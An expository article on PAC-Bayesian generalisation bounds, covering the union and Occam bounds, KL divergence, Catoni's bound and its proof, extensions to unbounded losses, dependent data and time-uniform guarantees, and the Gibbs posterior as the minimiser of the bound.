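# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds for exponentially weighted, randomised predictors

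## Why a rule chosen after seeing the data needs a correction

PAC-Bayesian bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory that limit the error of a randomised predictor on new data. The predictor draws a rule at random from a probability distribution over many candidate rules. The bound is computed from the average error of those rules on the training data and the distance between the distribution and another one fixed before the data arrived. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", because the guarantee allows some error and holds only with high probability. The bounds apply to many kinds of predictor, from decision trees to neural networks. They also single out one family of distributions, in which the weight of a rule falls exponentially with its training error.

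A rule chosen for its low error on some data will usually have a higher error on new data. Correcting for this is simple when the rule comes from a finite list, and PAC-Bayesian bounds extend the correction to cases where no such list exists.

### One rule, fixed in advance

In supervised learning, an example is a pair (x, y), such as an e-mail and its label, "spam" or "not spam". A rule h, also called a hypothesis or a classifier, assigns a label to each x, and a loss function scores that label against y. The loss here always lies between 0 and 1. The most common choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

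The true risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new example. With the 0-1 loss, it is the probability of error. We do not know the distribution that examples come from, so we cannot compute R(h), but we can compute the empirical risk r(h), the average loss of h on the n training examples.

To connect these quantities, we assume that the training examples are independent draws from a single distribution and that future examples come from that same distribution. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. This breaks the assumptions, so none of the bounds below would cover that model.

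If someone fixed h without looking at the sample, r(h) is an average of n independent numbers, each with mean R(h). Hoeffding's inequality then limits the gap. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Shawe-Taylor (2024) describes the confidence parameter δ as "the probability of being misled by the training set". The true risk of h is a fixed number, so only r(h) is random. The inequality means that r(h) is rarely below the true risk by more than the square-root term.

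The proof is short, and PAC-Bayesian proofs reuse its parts. Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, begins by bounding the exponential of the gap R(h) − r(h). For every t > 0, the expected value of exp(tn(R(h) − r(h))) is at most exp(nt²/8), because the examples are independent and the loss is bounded. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds a level a > 0 with probability at most its mean divided by a. The gap therefore exceeds s with probability at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). This bound is smallest at t = 4s, where it equals exp(−2ns²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for s gives the square root above.

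With n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.039. A classifier fixed in advance that errs on 26% of the 1000 examples therefore has a bound of 0.299 on its error rate.

### What selection does to the guarantee

Suppose now that the learner keeps whichever of 100 classifiers has the lowest empirical risk. The choice depends on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the chosen classifier. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by a single trial shot. If enough poor archers try out, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by accident and go to the competition.

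If each of the 100 guarantees failed with its full 5% probability, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. A guarantee fails when a rule's empirical risk is far below its true risk, and choosing the rule with the lowest empirical risk tends to select such a rule.

Seldin also gives an extreme case, in which a university has 2n students and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The class of rules contains every assignment of "even" and "odd" to the ID numbers, 2²ⁿ in all. After n students have been sampled, some rule in the class fits them all and has zero empirical risk. But the sample covers at most half the students, and the rule's predictions for the rest are no better than chance, so its expected true risk is at least 1/4, however large n is.

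The usual repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Allow each of M rules a failure probability of δ/M instead of δ. The chance that any of the guarantees fails is then at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all M rules at once,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ).

Because this bound holds for every rule simultaneously, it holds for whichever rule the learner picks, by any procedure. Alquier gives an example with 100 classifiers, n = 1000, a best empirical risk of 0.26 and δ = 0.05. Since ln(100/0.05) is 7.60, the correction is 0.062 and the bound is about 0.322. That correction is 0.023 larger than the one for a single fixed rule. With 10,000 classifiers the bound would still be only 0.338, because the correction depends on the number of classifiers, M, only through ln M. The same calculation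 applies to ordinary validation, where a held-out set is used to choose among candidates trained earlier on separate data.

The logarithm does not help enough when the class is a neural network. Alquier's second example takes greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels and a network with one layer of 100 hidden units, in which every weight is either −1 or +1. That makes 1,000,100 weights and 2 to the power 1,000,100 possible networks. Suppose that one of them classifies all of n = 10,000 training images correctly. The bound is then

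0 + √( 693,219 / 20,000 ) ≈ 5.9.

Alquier prints 13.58, but the formula gives 5.89. Both values exceed 1, the largest possible error probability, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it is no better than what was known without data. A million images would lower the bound to 0.59, which is still worse than tossing a coin on a balanced two-class problem. Lowering it to 0.1 would take nearly 35 million images.

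This does not show that the network predicts badly, since the bound is only an upper limit on its error. The union bound is loose because it adds up failure probabilities as if no two failures ever coincided, although two networks that differ in one weight will mostly fail on the same samples. It also adds a term for every network in the class, including those that no one would expect to predict well.

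### Unequal shares of the failure probability

The charge for unpromising rules is the easier of these to reduce, because nothing forces the shares to be equal. Choose numbers π(h) ≥ 0 that sum to at most 1, before seeing the sample, and let the guarantee for h fail with probability π(h)δ. The total is still at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all h at once,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

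Seldin describes δ as a "confidence budget" that π distributes among the rules. The result is called the Occam's razor bound. It replaces ln M with ln(1/π(h)), which varies from rule to rule. Setting π(h) = 1/M for every rule recovers the earlier bound.

With the same 100 classifiers, the learner could assign half the failure probability to one favourite and split the rest equally among the other 99. If the favourite turns out to have the lowest empirical risk, 0.26, its bound is 0.303, compared with 0.322 under an equal split. If another classifier has the lowest risk, also 0.26, its bound is 0.324, so a wrong guess raises the bound by only 0.002. The learner may not look at the results first and then assign the whole failure probability to the winner. That would give the earlier figure of 0.299, which no theorem supports, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a failure probability fixed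 independently of the sample.

Unequal shares also let the bound cover infinite classes. Seldin counts 2 to the power 2^d binary decision trees of depth d and splits a share of 1/2^(d+1) evenly among them. The shares over all depths sum to 1. With n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.075 for a tree of depth 3 and 0.60 for a tree of depth 10. The learner may pick a tree of any depth, but a deep tree must fit the data far better than a shallow one to get an equally good bound.

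McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, interprets the same term as a length in bits. A rule that takes b bits to write down can have the share 2^(−b), which makes the term b ln 2. The binary network has a large correction because it takes a million bits to describe and there are only 10,000 examples. A different π can shorten some descriptions. Under McAllester's scheme for sparse rules, the term is about 1,465 for a vector of a million weights with only 100 non-zero, each of those −1 or +1, compared with 693,000 for the binary network, so the correction at n = 10,000 falls to 0.27. If no network this sparse fits the images, however, the bound will still be poor because r(h) will be large.

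### From one rule to a distribution over rules

With real-valued weights this method breaks down. A continuous distribution gives each single rule probability zero, so ln(1/π(h)) is infinite. PAC-Bayesian bounds avoid the problem by no longer asking for a single rule. The learner returns a whole distribution instead, and four terms describe the new situation:

- The **prior** π is a distribution over rules, fixed independently of the data on which one computes the bound.
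- The **posterior** ρ is any distribution over rules, and it may depend on the data.
- The **randomised predictor** draws a fresh rule from ρ for each new x and returns that rule's label. Many papers call it the Gibbs classifier.
- The **Gibbs risk** is the true risk averaged over rules drawn from ρ, and so the expected loss of the randomised predictor.

In place of ln(1/π(h)) the bounds have the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the posterior from the prior. For a countable class it is

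KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h) ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ),

with an integral over densities in the continuous case. It is zero when ρ = π and positive otherwise. It is infinite if ρ puts weight where π has none.

For example, suppose there are two rules, with prior π giving each probability 1/2 and posterior ρ giving them 0.9 and 0.1. Then KL(ρ‖π) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. The divergence is ln 2 = 0.693 if the posterior puts all its probability on the first rule, and zero if it stays at 1/2 each. The order of the arguments matters, since KL(π‖ρ) in the first case is 0.511.

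For a posterior concentrated on one rule h, the KL divergence reduces to ln(1/π(h)), the penalty in the Occam bound. For any other posterior ρ on a countable class, it is the average of ln(1/π(h)) under ρ minus the entropy of ρ, which measures how widely ρ spreads. In the example, that is 0.693 − 0.325. Seldin regards the entropy as a bonus for not selecting where selection is unnecessary. If two rules have the same prior weight and fit the data equally well, splitting the posterior between them lowers the KL divergence without changing the empirical risk.

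Continuous classes now have finite corrections too. Alquier (2025) shows in *PAC-Bayes bounds* that when the prior is uniform on a region and the posterior is uniform on a part of it, the KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of their volumes. Consider rules that label a number x by whether it exceeds a threshold, with a uniform prior for the threshold on the interval from −1 to 1. If the posterior is uniform on an interval of length 0.02, the learner has narrowed the threshold to a hundredth of its range, and the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6, the same as for picking one rule out of 100.

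Extending a bound from single rules to distributions over rules adds a small correction of its own. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) compares the two kinds of bound for a posterior concentrated on one rule and finds that a widely used PAC-Bayesian bound adds ln(2√n) to the complexity term. At n = 1000 this is 4.1, nearly as large as the correction for choosing among 100 rules.

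### "Prior" and "posterior" without Bayes' rule

PAC-Bayesian theory borrows Bayesian vocabulary, but its prior π is not a claim about how probable each rule is. Bayesian inference begins with a joint distribution over rules and data, in which the prior gives the probability of each rule. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into the posterior, and the conclusions are only as good as the prior and the model. McAllester's tutorial, by contrast, assumes no relationship between the learner's weighting of rules and the distribution of examples in nature. The bound still holds if π is badly chosen, though it will be loose, but it can fail if π is adjusted to the sample. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) introduces π as a model of prior belief, which is harmless as motivation, but the proofs don't use that interpretation.

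The posterior can also be chosen freely, because the bounds hold for all ρ at once. They therefore cover the Bayesian posterior, but Seldin notes that the posterior that minimises the bound is typically different. One reason is that, unlike the Bayesian posterior, it depends on the choice of loss function.

### Origin

In *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, McAllester (2003) credits Barron with a very similar guarantee for single rules in 1991, but that guarantee depended on unknown true risks, so a learner could not compute it from the data. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) gave the first result described as both PAC and Bayesian. As Shawe-Taylor later summarised it in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, the result bounded the true risk using the volume of a sphere that fits inside the set of rules consistent with the training data.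 The bound still depended on the dimension of the space. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) then gave the bound with ln(1/π(h)) for countable classes, and its 1999 journal version states its theorems for an arbitrary prior on an arbitrary class of rules. Also in 1999, McAllester's *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* replaced ln(1/π(h)) with the KL divergence and proved the bound for every posterior simultaneously.

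## The argument behind the bound, premise by premise

The simplest PAC-Bayesian bound for a whole distribution of rules comes from work that Catoni published in 2003. Before seeing the data, fix a prior π, a sample size n, a confidence parameter δ and a constant λ > 0. Assume that the losses lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every posterior ρ satisfies

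E_ρ R(h) ≤ E_ρ r(h) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

E_ρ is the average over rules drawn from ρ, so the left side is the Gibbs risk. The constant λ is called the inverse temperature. Increasing it raises the correction term λ/(8n) and lowers the other correction term, which contains the KL divergence.

We can check the new bound on the 100 classifiers from before. With a uniform prior and a posterior concentrated on one classifier, the KL divergence is ln 100. For n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the best λ is about 247, which makes each correction term 0.031. The total is 0.062, the same as the union bound, so the new bound is no looser in the finite case.

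### The proof

The proof, which follows Alquier, starts with one rule h chosen without the data. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality already bounded the expected exponential of the gap between its two risks. In terms of λ, with E_S for the average over samples, that result is

E_S exp( λ(R(h) − r(h)) ) ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ).

This inequality uses only the range of the loss, so it treats every rule as if its loss had the largest variance possible on that range, 1/4. A rule that errs 2% of the time has a loss variance of 0.0196, and when λ is small compared with n, its true exponent is about a thirteenth of λ²/(8n). The inequality is therefore much looser than necessary for accurate rules, and most sharper bounds work by closing part of this gap.

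We then average both sides over rules drawn from the prior. The right side is the same for every rule, so averaging leaves it unchanged and does not itself loosen the bound.

The left side is then an average over rules of an average over samples. Swap the two. The swap is legitimate, and exact, because the exponential is never negative and π does not depend on the sample. Write W for the inner average after the swap:

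W = E_π exp( λ(R(h) − r(h)) ), with E_S W ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ).

W is random, with a single value for each sample. We cannot compute it because it depends on the unknown true risks, but its expected value has a known upper bound.

The posterior enters through the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Kullback gave it for finite classes in 1959, and Donsker and Varadhan proved the general case in the 1970s. For any bounded function g on the class of rules,

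ln E_π exp(g(h)) = sup over ρ of [ E_ρ g(h) − KL(ρ‖π) ].

To prove it, let π_g be the distribution that reweights the prior in proportion to exp(g(h)). Its density relative to π is exp(g(h)) divided by E_π exp(g). Putting this density into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(ρ‖π_g) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ g(h) + ln E_π exp(g(h)).

The left side is never negative and is zero at ρ = π_g, so E_ρ g − KL(ρ‖π) is at most ln E_π exp(g), with equality at ρ = π_g. For example, suppose two rules each have prior 1/2, and g is ln 9 on the first and 0 on the second. Then E_π exp(g) = 5, whose logarithm is 1.609. The reweighted distribution π_g puts probability 0.9 on the first rule and 0.1 on the second. At ρ = π_g, E_ρ g = 1.978 and KL(ρ‖π) = 0.368, and their difference is also 1.609.

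With g(h) = λ(R(h) − r(h)), the formula implies that for every ρ at once

λ E_ρ( R(h) − r(h) ) − KL(ρ‖π) ≤ ln W.

The identity in the proof also shows that this step loses KL(ρ‖π_g), where π_g puts most weight on the rules whose empirical risk is furthest below their true risk. The step is exact only if the learner's posterior ρ is π_g, the worst case. Any other posterior leaves some slack, which the learner cannot measure without knowing the true risks.

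The last step uses Markov's inequality to show that W exceeds exp(λ²/(8n))/δ with probability at most δ. On all other samples, ln W ≤ λ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ). Substituting this and dividing by λ gives the bound.

Markov's inequality is exact only for a quantity that always equals either zero or the threshold, and W takes other values. For a single rule with true risk 1/2, the exponential-moment inequality is nearly exact and the KL divergence is zero. With n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the bound has a correction of 0.039, whereas by the normal approximation a correction of 0.026 would be enough on 95% of samples. Markov's inequality therefore accounts for about a third of the correction in this case.

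### Why the posterior is free and λ is not

The proof applies Markov's inequality to W, which does not involve the posterior ρ. If a sample keeps W below the threshold, the resulting inequality holds for every distribution over the rules, including whichever one the learner later chooses. The failure probability is therefore still δ whether the learner runs gradient descent, tries twenty algorithms and keeps the best, or picks ρ by hand. Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, gives this as the justification for calling ρ a posterior.

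The order of the quantifiers matters, as Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023) stress in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*. The prior, δ, n and λ come before "with probability at least 1 − δ", and "for all ρ" comes after it. Moving "for all ρ" to the front would give a true but much weaker theorem. If ρ is fixed in advance, the average loss on each example is a number between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. The KL divergence is needed only because ρ may be chosen after seeing the data.

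The learner cannot choose λ after seeing the data, but the best value, √(8n(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))), depends on the posterior and so on the data. A λ twice or half the best value raises the correction by only 25%. The learner can also list m values in advance and share δ among them by a union bound, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(m/δ). Alquier recommends powers of e between 1 and n. For n = 1000 there are seven, so the complexity term grows by ln 7, or about 1.95. One of them normally lies within a factor of 1.65 of the best λ, and the mismatch then raises the correction by at most 13%.

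### What breaks if the prior depends on the data

Suppose that x is a random point between 0 and 1 and that its label is a fair coin flip independent of x. Every rule then has a true risk of 1/2, but a rule that returns the training label for each x in the training set and 0 for every other x has an empirical risk of zero.

Suppose a learner waits for the sample, then puts the whole prior and the whole posterior on this memorising rule. The KL divergence between them is zero. With n = 1000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 155, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.039 on the risk, but the true risk is 0.5. This happens on every sample, so the guarantee fails with probability 1 instead of at most 0.05.

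The proof fails where it swaps the order of the averages. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each fixed rule, but there is no longer a fixed distribution of rules to average over. The expected value of W should be at most exp(λ²/(8n)), which is 20 here, but it is exp(λ/2), or about e⁷⁷. A prior chosen without looking at the sample would give the memorising rule probability zero for almost every sample. The KL divergence would then be infinite and the bound vacuous, as it should be for a learner that has only memorised coin flips.

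A prior that depends on the data can invalidate the bound even in less blatant cases. If 100 classifiers guess labels by independent coin flips and the learner puts the whole prior on whichever does best on 1000 examples, the "95%" guarantee fails on about 53% of samples. With a uniform prior, the bound for the same classifier fails on about 0.5%. Some data-dependent priors are harmless, such as one fitted on examples that the bound does not use.

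### Losses without an upper limit

Many common losses are unbounded. Squared error has no maximum when labels can be any real number, and neither does the negative log-likelihood, the loss that connects these bounds to Bayesian inference.

Alquier points out that the proof needs bounded losses and independent examples only for Hoeffding's inequality. Any other bound on the exponential moment can replace that inequality without changing the remaining steps. The bound need not hold for each rule separately, because the proof uses only the average of the exponential moment under the prior.

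The mildest extension is to sub-Gaussian losses, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The definition is that, for some constant σ and every real s,

E exp( s(ℓ − E ℓ) ) ≤ exp( s²σ²/2 ),

where ℓ is the loss on a random example. A loss between 0 and 1 satisfies this with σ = 1/2. If the examples are independent and every rule's loss is sub-Gaussian with the same σ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ,

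E_ρ R(h) ≤ E_ρ r(h) + λσ²/(2n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

(Alquier writes the condition with a constant C in place of σ²/2 and prints C² in the theorem, but the definition gives C.) Variables with slightly heavier tails, such as a squared normal variable, satisfy a similar inequality only for small s. This limits λ to at most a constant multiple of n, which rarely matters because the best λ usually grows like √n.

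The bound requires knowing σ, which cannot be determined from the sample. Suppose that a rule has a loss of 1000 on one example in a thousand and zero on the rest. Its true risk is 1, but 37% of samples of size 1000 contain none of the high-loss examples and so have an empirical risk of zero. If the loss is a million and occurs once in a million examples, the true risk is still 1, but 99.9% of samples of that size have an empirical risk of zero. Any useful bound for unbounded losses therefore needs an assumption about rare, large losses that does not come from the data.

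That assumption can be quite weak when losses are never negative. To bound the true risk from above, the proof needs only to rule out that the losses in the sample fall far below their mean, and a non-negative loss cannot fall below zero. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) uses the inequality e^y ≤ 1 + y + y²/2, valid for y ≤ 0. Setting y = −sℓ and averaging gives, for s > 0,

E exp( s(E ℓ − ℓ) ) ≤ exp( s² E[ℓ²]/2 ).

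The exponential moment is therefore finite whenever the second moment E[ℓ²] is. Chugg and colleagues turn this kind of inequality into a PAC-Bayesian theorem. For independent examples from one distribution and a fixed n, it reads

E_ρ R(h) ≤ E_ρ r(h) + (λ/(2n)) E_ρ E[ℓ²] + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

The learner has to know a cap on the second moment. In the one-in-a-thousand example, the second moment is 1000, and the best correction for that single rule at n = 1000 and δ = 0.05 is 2.4, which is enough to cover the true risk of 1. In the one-in-a-million example, the second moment is a million and the correction is 77, which leaves the bound correct but useless.

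The bound converges more slowly when the loss has no bounded second moment. Aminian, in *Generalization Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses*, assumes only a bounded moment of order 1 + ε, for ε between 0 and 1, and obtains a rate of n^(−ε/(1+ε)). For ε = 1 this is the usual 1/√n. For ε = 1/2 it is n^(−1/3), so halving the correction takes eight times as much data rather than four times.

Losses that can be negative and have heavy tails on both sides need another method. Alquier describes a bound that he and Guedj proved in 2018, which avoids exponentials altogether. If the variance of every rule's loss is at most κ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ,

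E_ρ R(h) ≤ E_ρ r(h) + √( κ(1 + χ²(ρ‖π)) / (nδ) ).

Here 1 + χ²(ρ‖π) is the prior average of the squared density ratio of ρ to π. The bound can be loose because this quantity can be much larger than the KL divergence, and because the bound contains 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). For a posterior concentrated on one of 100 equally weighted rules, 1 + χ² is 100, while the KL divergence is 4.6. At δ = 0.001, with ρ = π, the correction is 31.6 times √(κ/n), while the second-moment bound for non-negative losses multiplies √(E[ℓ²]/n) by only 3.7. Alquier notes that Ohnishi and Honorio later greatly improved the dependence on δ.

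With heavy tails, a single enormous loss can also inflate the empirical risk of a good rule. The upper bound on the true risk is then valid but too large, and the learner may reject the rule. Holland therefore replaces the empirical risk with an average of softly truncated losses. After division by a scale s that grows like √n, a loss u counts as u − u³/6 when |u| ≤ √2, and as a constant beyond that. If the losses have three bounded moments, the resulting bound again depends on the KL divergence and ln(1/δ). But it has an extra term, which compares the prior average of an exponential of √n times the estimation error with the same average without the √n. Alquier writes that this term worsens the rate when the losses are not sub-Gaussian, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) also notes that it may grow with n. Holland's method therefore restores the logarithmic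 dependence on 1/δ but does not guarantee the 1/√n rate in general.

### Examples that depend on one another

The proof still works if the examples are independent but each has its own distribution. R(h) then means the average of the n separate risks.

Dependence between examples is more serious. If every example appears ten times in the sample, r(h) is an average of only n/10 independent losses. The exponent in the first step is then ten times larger, and the best correction grows by a factor of √10, about 3.2. A learner who counts the copies as fresh examples gets a bound that is too small.

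Time series usually have a weaker form of this problem, since neighbouring values resemble each other but distant ones hardly do. Mixing conditions make this precise. For example, the α-mixing coefficient at lag k is the largest covariance between a function of the present value and a function of the value k steps later, when both functions lie between 0 and 1. If these coefficients fall fast enough, versions of Hoeffding's inequality still hold with worse constants. Alquier gives an example of a bound for rules that predict each value of a stationary series from the one before. It has the same form as the χ² bound above, but replaces κ with a constant that grows with the sum of the cube roots of the mixing coefficients.

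A recent theorem of this type keeps the KL divergence. Petreczky, Al Ahab and Leth (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems*, study systems with a hidden state that changes linearly from step to step, driven by noise. Engineers use such models for physical processes that they want to control. The learner sees a single time series of length N, and the rules are stable linear systems that predict the next output. If the noise is bounded, then for any δ < 1/2 and any length N ≥ 4 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, for all ρ,

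E_ρ R(h) ≤ E_ρ r(h) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + C ) / √N.

R(h) is the long-run prediction loss, and the theorem takes λ = √N. Much of the bound's size comes from C, which depends on how long a disturbance persists, both in the system that produces the data and in the predictors. Consider a one-dimensional system in which a disturbance keeps a fraction γ of its size at each step. With unit gains, one component of C is 1/(1 − γ)², which is 4 for γ = 0.5, 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The learner does not know γ for the real system, so it has to assume a limit on it. Noise that is sub-Gaussian but unbounded adds a factor of ln N for Lipschitz losses, which change at most in proportion to the prediction error, and (ln N)^(3/2) for the squared loss, with larger constants in both cases. These rates are slow, but they improve on an earlier bound for such systems without inputs, which did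 not shrink to zero as the series grew longer.

Martingale methods allow much more general dependence, but they bound the average of μ_1(h), …, μ_n(h) instead of R(h), where μ_i(h) is the expected loss of h on example i given all earlier examples. Given those earlier examples, the difference between μ_i(h) and the actual loss on example i has mean zero, so these differences form a martingale difference sequence. Hoeffding's inequality then applies one example at a time, whatever the dependence, and the basic bound for bounded losses is unchanged.

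The bound now covers the average of the μ_i(h), which is the risk along the path the data took. This average is informative about the next example only if the conditional risk stays the same over time. Chugg and colleagues therefore warn that there is "no free lunch" in dropping the independence assumption, and that the bounds may be meaningless for badly behaved data.

The martingale version is most natural when a learner's earlier actions affect which data it sees later. In a bandit problem, for example, the learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) surveys the martingale bounds for this setting, including versions of Hoeffding's inequality, versions that use the variance, and one for unbounded differences.

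### A sample size that the data help to choose

A learner who collects data in batches may compute the bound after each batch and stop as soon as it is low enough. The sample size then depends on the data, a case the basic theorem does not cover. If a single rule has true risk 1/2 and the learner recomputes the bound at every n with the best λ for that n, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that, with probability 1, the bound fails at some n.

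Chugg and colleagues repair this by following each rule through time. Keep λ and n fixed, let t be the number of examples seen so far, write ℓ_i(h) for the loss on example i, and define

M_t(h) = exp( (λ/n) Σ_{i≤t} (R(h) − ℓ_i(h)) − tλ²/(8n²) ).

By Hoeffding's inequality, each new example multiplies M_t(h) by a factor whose expected value is at most 1. M_t(h) is therefore a non-negative supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current one. The average of M_t(h) over the prior π is also a supermartingale if π does not depend on the data. The Donsker–Varadhan formula applies to this average at every t.

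Ville's inequality then replaces Markov's. It states that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. If the process is frozen when it first reaches 1/δ, its mean is still at most 1 at every time t. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it has reached 1/δ by time t is therefore at most δ. This holds for every t, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is also at most δ.

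The result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t ≥ 1 and all ρ at once,

E_ρ R(h) ≤ E_ρ r_t(h) + λ/(8n) + n( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / (λt),

where r_t(h) is the empirical risk on the first t examples. At t = n this is exactly the basic bound, so the guarantee at every other sample size comes free. What the learner gives up is tightness away from n, because λ/(8n) does not shrink as more data arrive.

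The learner can avoid committing to one n by also averaging M_t(h) over many values of λ. Chugg and colleagues use a normal distribution over λ and obtain a correction of √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(t/δ))/t) at every t. The table gives the corrections for a posterior concentrated on one of 100 rules, with a uniform prior and δ = 0.05. The last column gives the basic bound for a learner who fixed that sample size in advance and chose the best λ for it.

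| Examples seen, t | Valid at every t, tuned to n = 1000 | Valid at every t, averaged over λ | Valid at this t only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.154 | 0.229 | 0.123 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.062 |
| 4,000 | 0.039 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Someone who knows roughly how much data will arrive should tune λ to that amount. Averaging over λ is worthwhile only when the final sample size could be many times larger than expected.

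Another option is a weighted list of λ values. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) uses one in a bound for monitoring the outputs of language models. Each λ on the list is half the previous one, and the value after j halvings gets a share of δ proportional to 1/(j + 1)². Because the best λ per example falls like 1/√t, nine halvings cover sample sizes that differ by a factor of up to about 260,000. The last value on the list adds only about 5.1 to the complexity term.

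This argument does not directly cover bounds that compare the two risks through a convex function, such as the binary-kl bounds. Chugg and colleagues treat them with a version of Ville's inequality that runs backwards in time. Making the bound hold at every t then adds at most 2 ln ln(2t) + 1.3 to the complexity term (about 5.4 at t = 1000) and can loosen the bound by a further factor of up to about two.

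Several premises can be dropped at once. In *PAC-Bayes with Unbounded Losses through Supermartingales* (2022), Haddouche and Guedj independently used Ville's inequality to prove a bound that holds at every sample size for losses with no upper limit. For independent examples from one distribution, it resembles the second-moment bound above. In the slightly tighter form that Chugg and colleagues give, a third of the second-moment term comes from the squared losses in the sample, so the learner has to assume a cap only for the other two thirds. The learner must still fix the prior and λ before the data arrive.

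## Exponential weights as the minimiser of the bound

The basic bound holds for every posterior at once, so the learner can look for the posterior with the lowest bound. With λ, n and δ fixed, only two terms depend on ρ, and the learner has to minimise their sum,

E_ρ r(h) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ.

Moving probability towards the rules with the fewest training errors lowers the mean empirical risk but usually raises the KL divergence.

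The identity behind the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives the exact solution. In the proof of the bound, the function g in that identity contained the unknown true risks. Setting g(h) = −λ r(h) instead uses only what the learner can compute, and the reweighted distribution becomes

ρ_λ(h) = π(h) exp(−λ r(h)) / Z, with Z = E_π exp(−λ r(h)).

This is the Gibbs posterior, and Z is its partition function. The names come from statistical physics, where a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). Empirical risk corresponds to energy and λ to 1/T.

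With this g, and after division by λ, the identity reads

E_ρ r(h) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ = −(1/λ) ln Z + KL(ρ‖ρ_λ)/λ.

Only the last term depends on ρ. It is zero when ρ = ρ_λ and positive otherwise, so the Gibbs posterior is the only minimiser, and the minimum is −(1/λ) ln Z. With probability at least 1 − δ, its Gibbs risk is therefore at most

−(1/λ) ln Z + λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ.

Replacing ρ_λ with any other posterior ρ raises the basic bound by exactly KL(ρ‖ρ_λ)/λ. This includes convenient substitutes, such as a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a neural network.

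Since Z is an average over the prior, the learner can compute the lowest value of the bound without constructing the posterior. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) uses this to assess features that are available only during training, such as biopsy results for a model that will later receive only scans. It compares ln Z for a class of rules that uses the extra features with ln Z for a class that does not. The class with the higher ln Z has the lower bound, although its true risk need not be lower. In the paper's tests on Gaussian mixtures and Gaussian-process classifiers, the difference in ln Z tracked the gain on test data.

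### Why the weights are exponential

Suppose the learner moves a small probability ε from rule a to rule b. The mean empirical risk changes by ε(r(b) − r(a)). The KL divergence changes by about

ε [ ln(ρ(b)/π(b)) − ln(ρ(a)/π(a)) ].

At the minimum no such move can help, in either direction, so the change in risk and the change in KL/λ must cancel. This requires

ln(ρ(b)/π(b)) − ln(ρ(a)/π(a)) = −λ( r(b) − r(a) ).

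The KL divergence is the posterior expectation of the logarithm of the posterior's density relative to the prior. At the optimum, this logarithm is linear in the empirical risk with slope −λ, so the density is exponential in the empirical risk. If the KL divergence is replaced by the χ² divergence from the bound for heavy-tailed losses, the same argument gives a density that decreases linearly with the empirical risk until it reaches zero.

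The empirical risk is an average over n examples, so the exponential factor exp(−λ r(h)) is a product of n factors, one per example. The learner can therefore update the weights as the examples arrive. With the 0-1 loss, each training error multiplies a rule's weight by exp(−λ/n).

Online learning uses the same update without assuming that the data are random. A forecaster sees one example at a time, predicts with the weighted average of the rules' predictions and then updates the weights. Alquier gives a standard theorem for this forecaster, for losses between 0 and 1 that are convex in the prediction. In terms of λ, its average loss over n rounds is at most −(1/λ) ln Z + λ/(8n) for any sequence of examples. This is the minimised PAC-Bayesian bound without the term ln(1/δ)/λ, which allows for the chance of an unrepresentative random sample and isn't needed here because no random sample is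 involved. The theorem bounds the loss only on the sequence itself, so a bound for new examples again requires an assumption about how they are generated.

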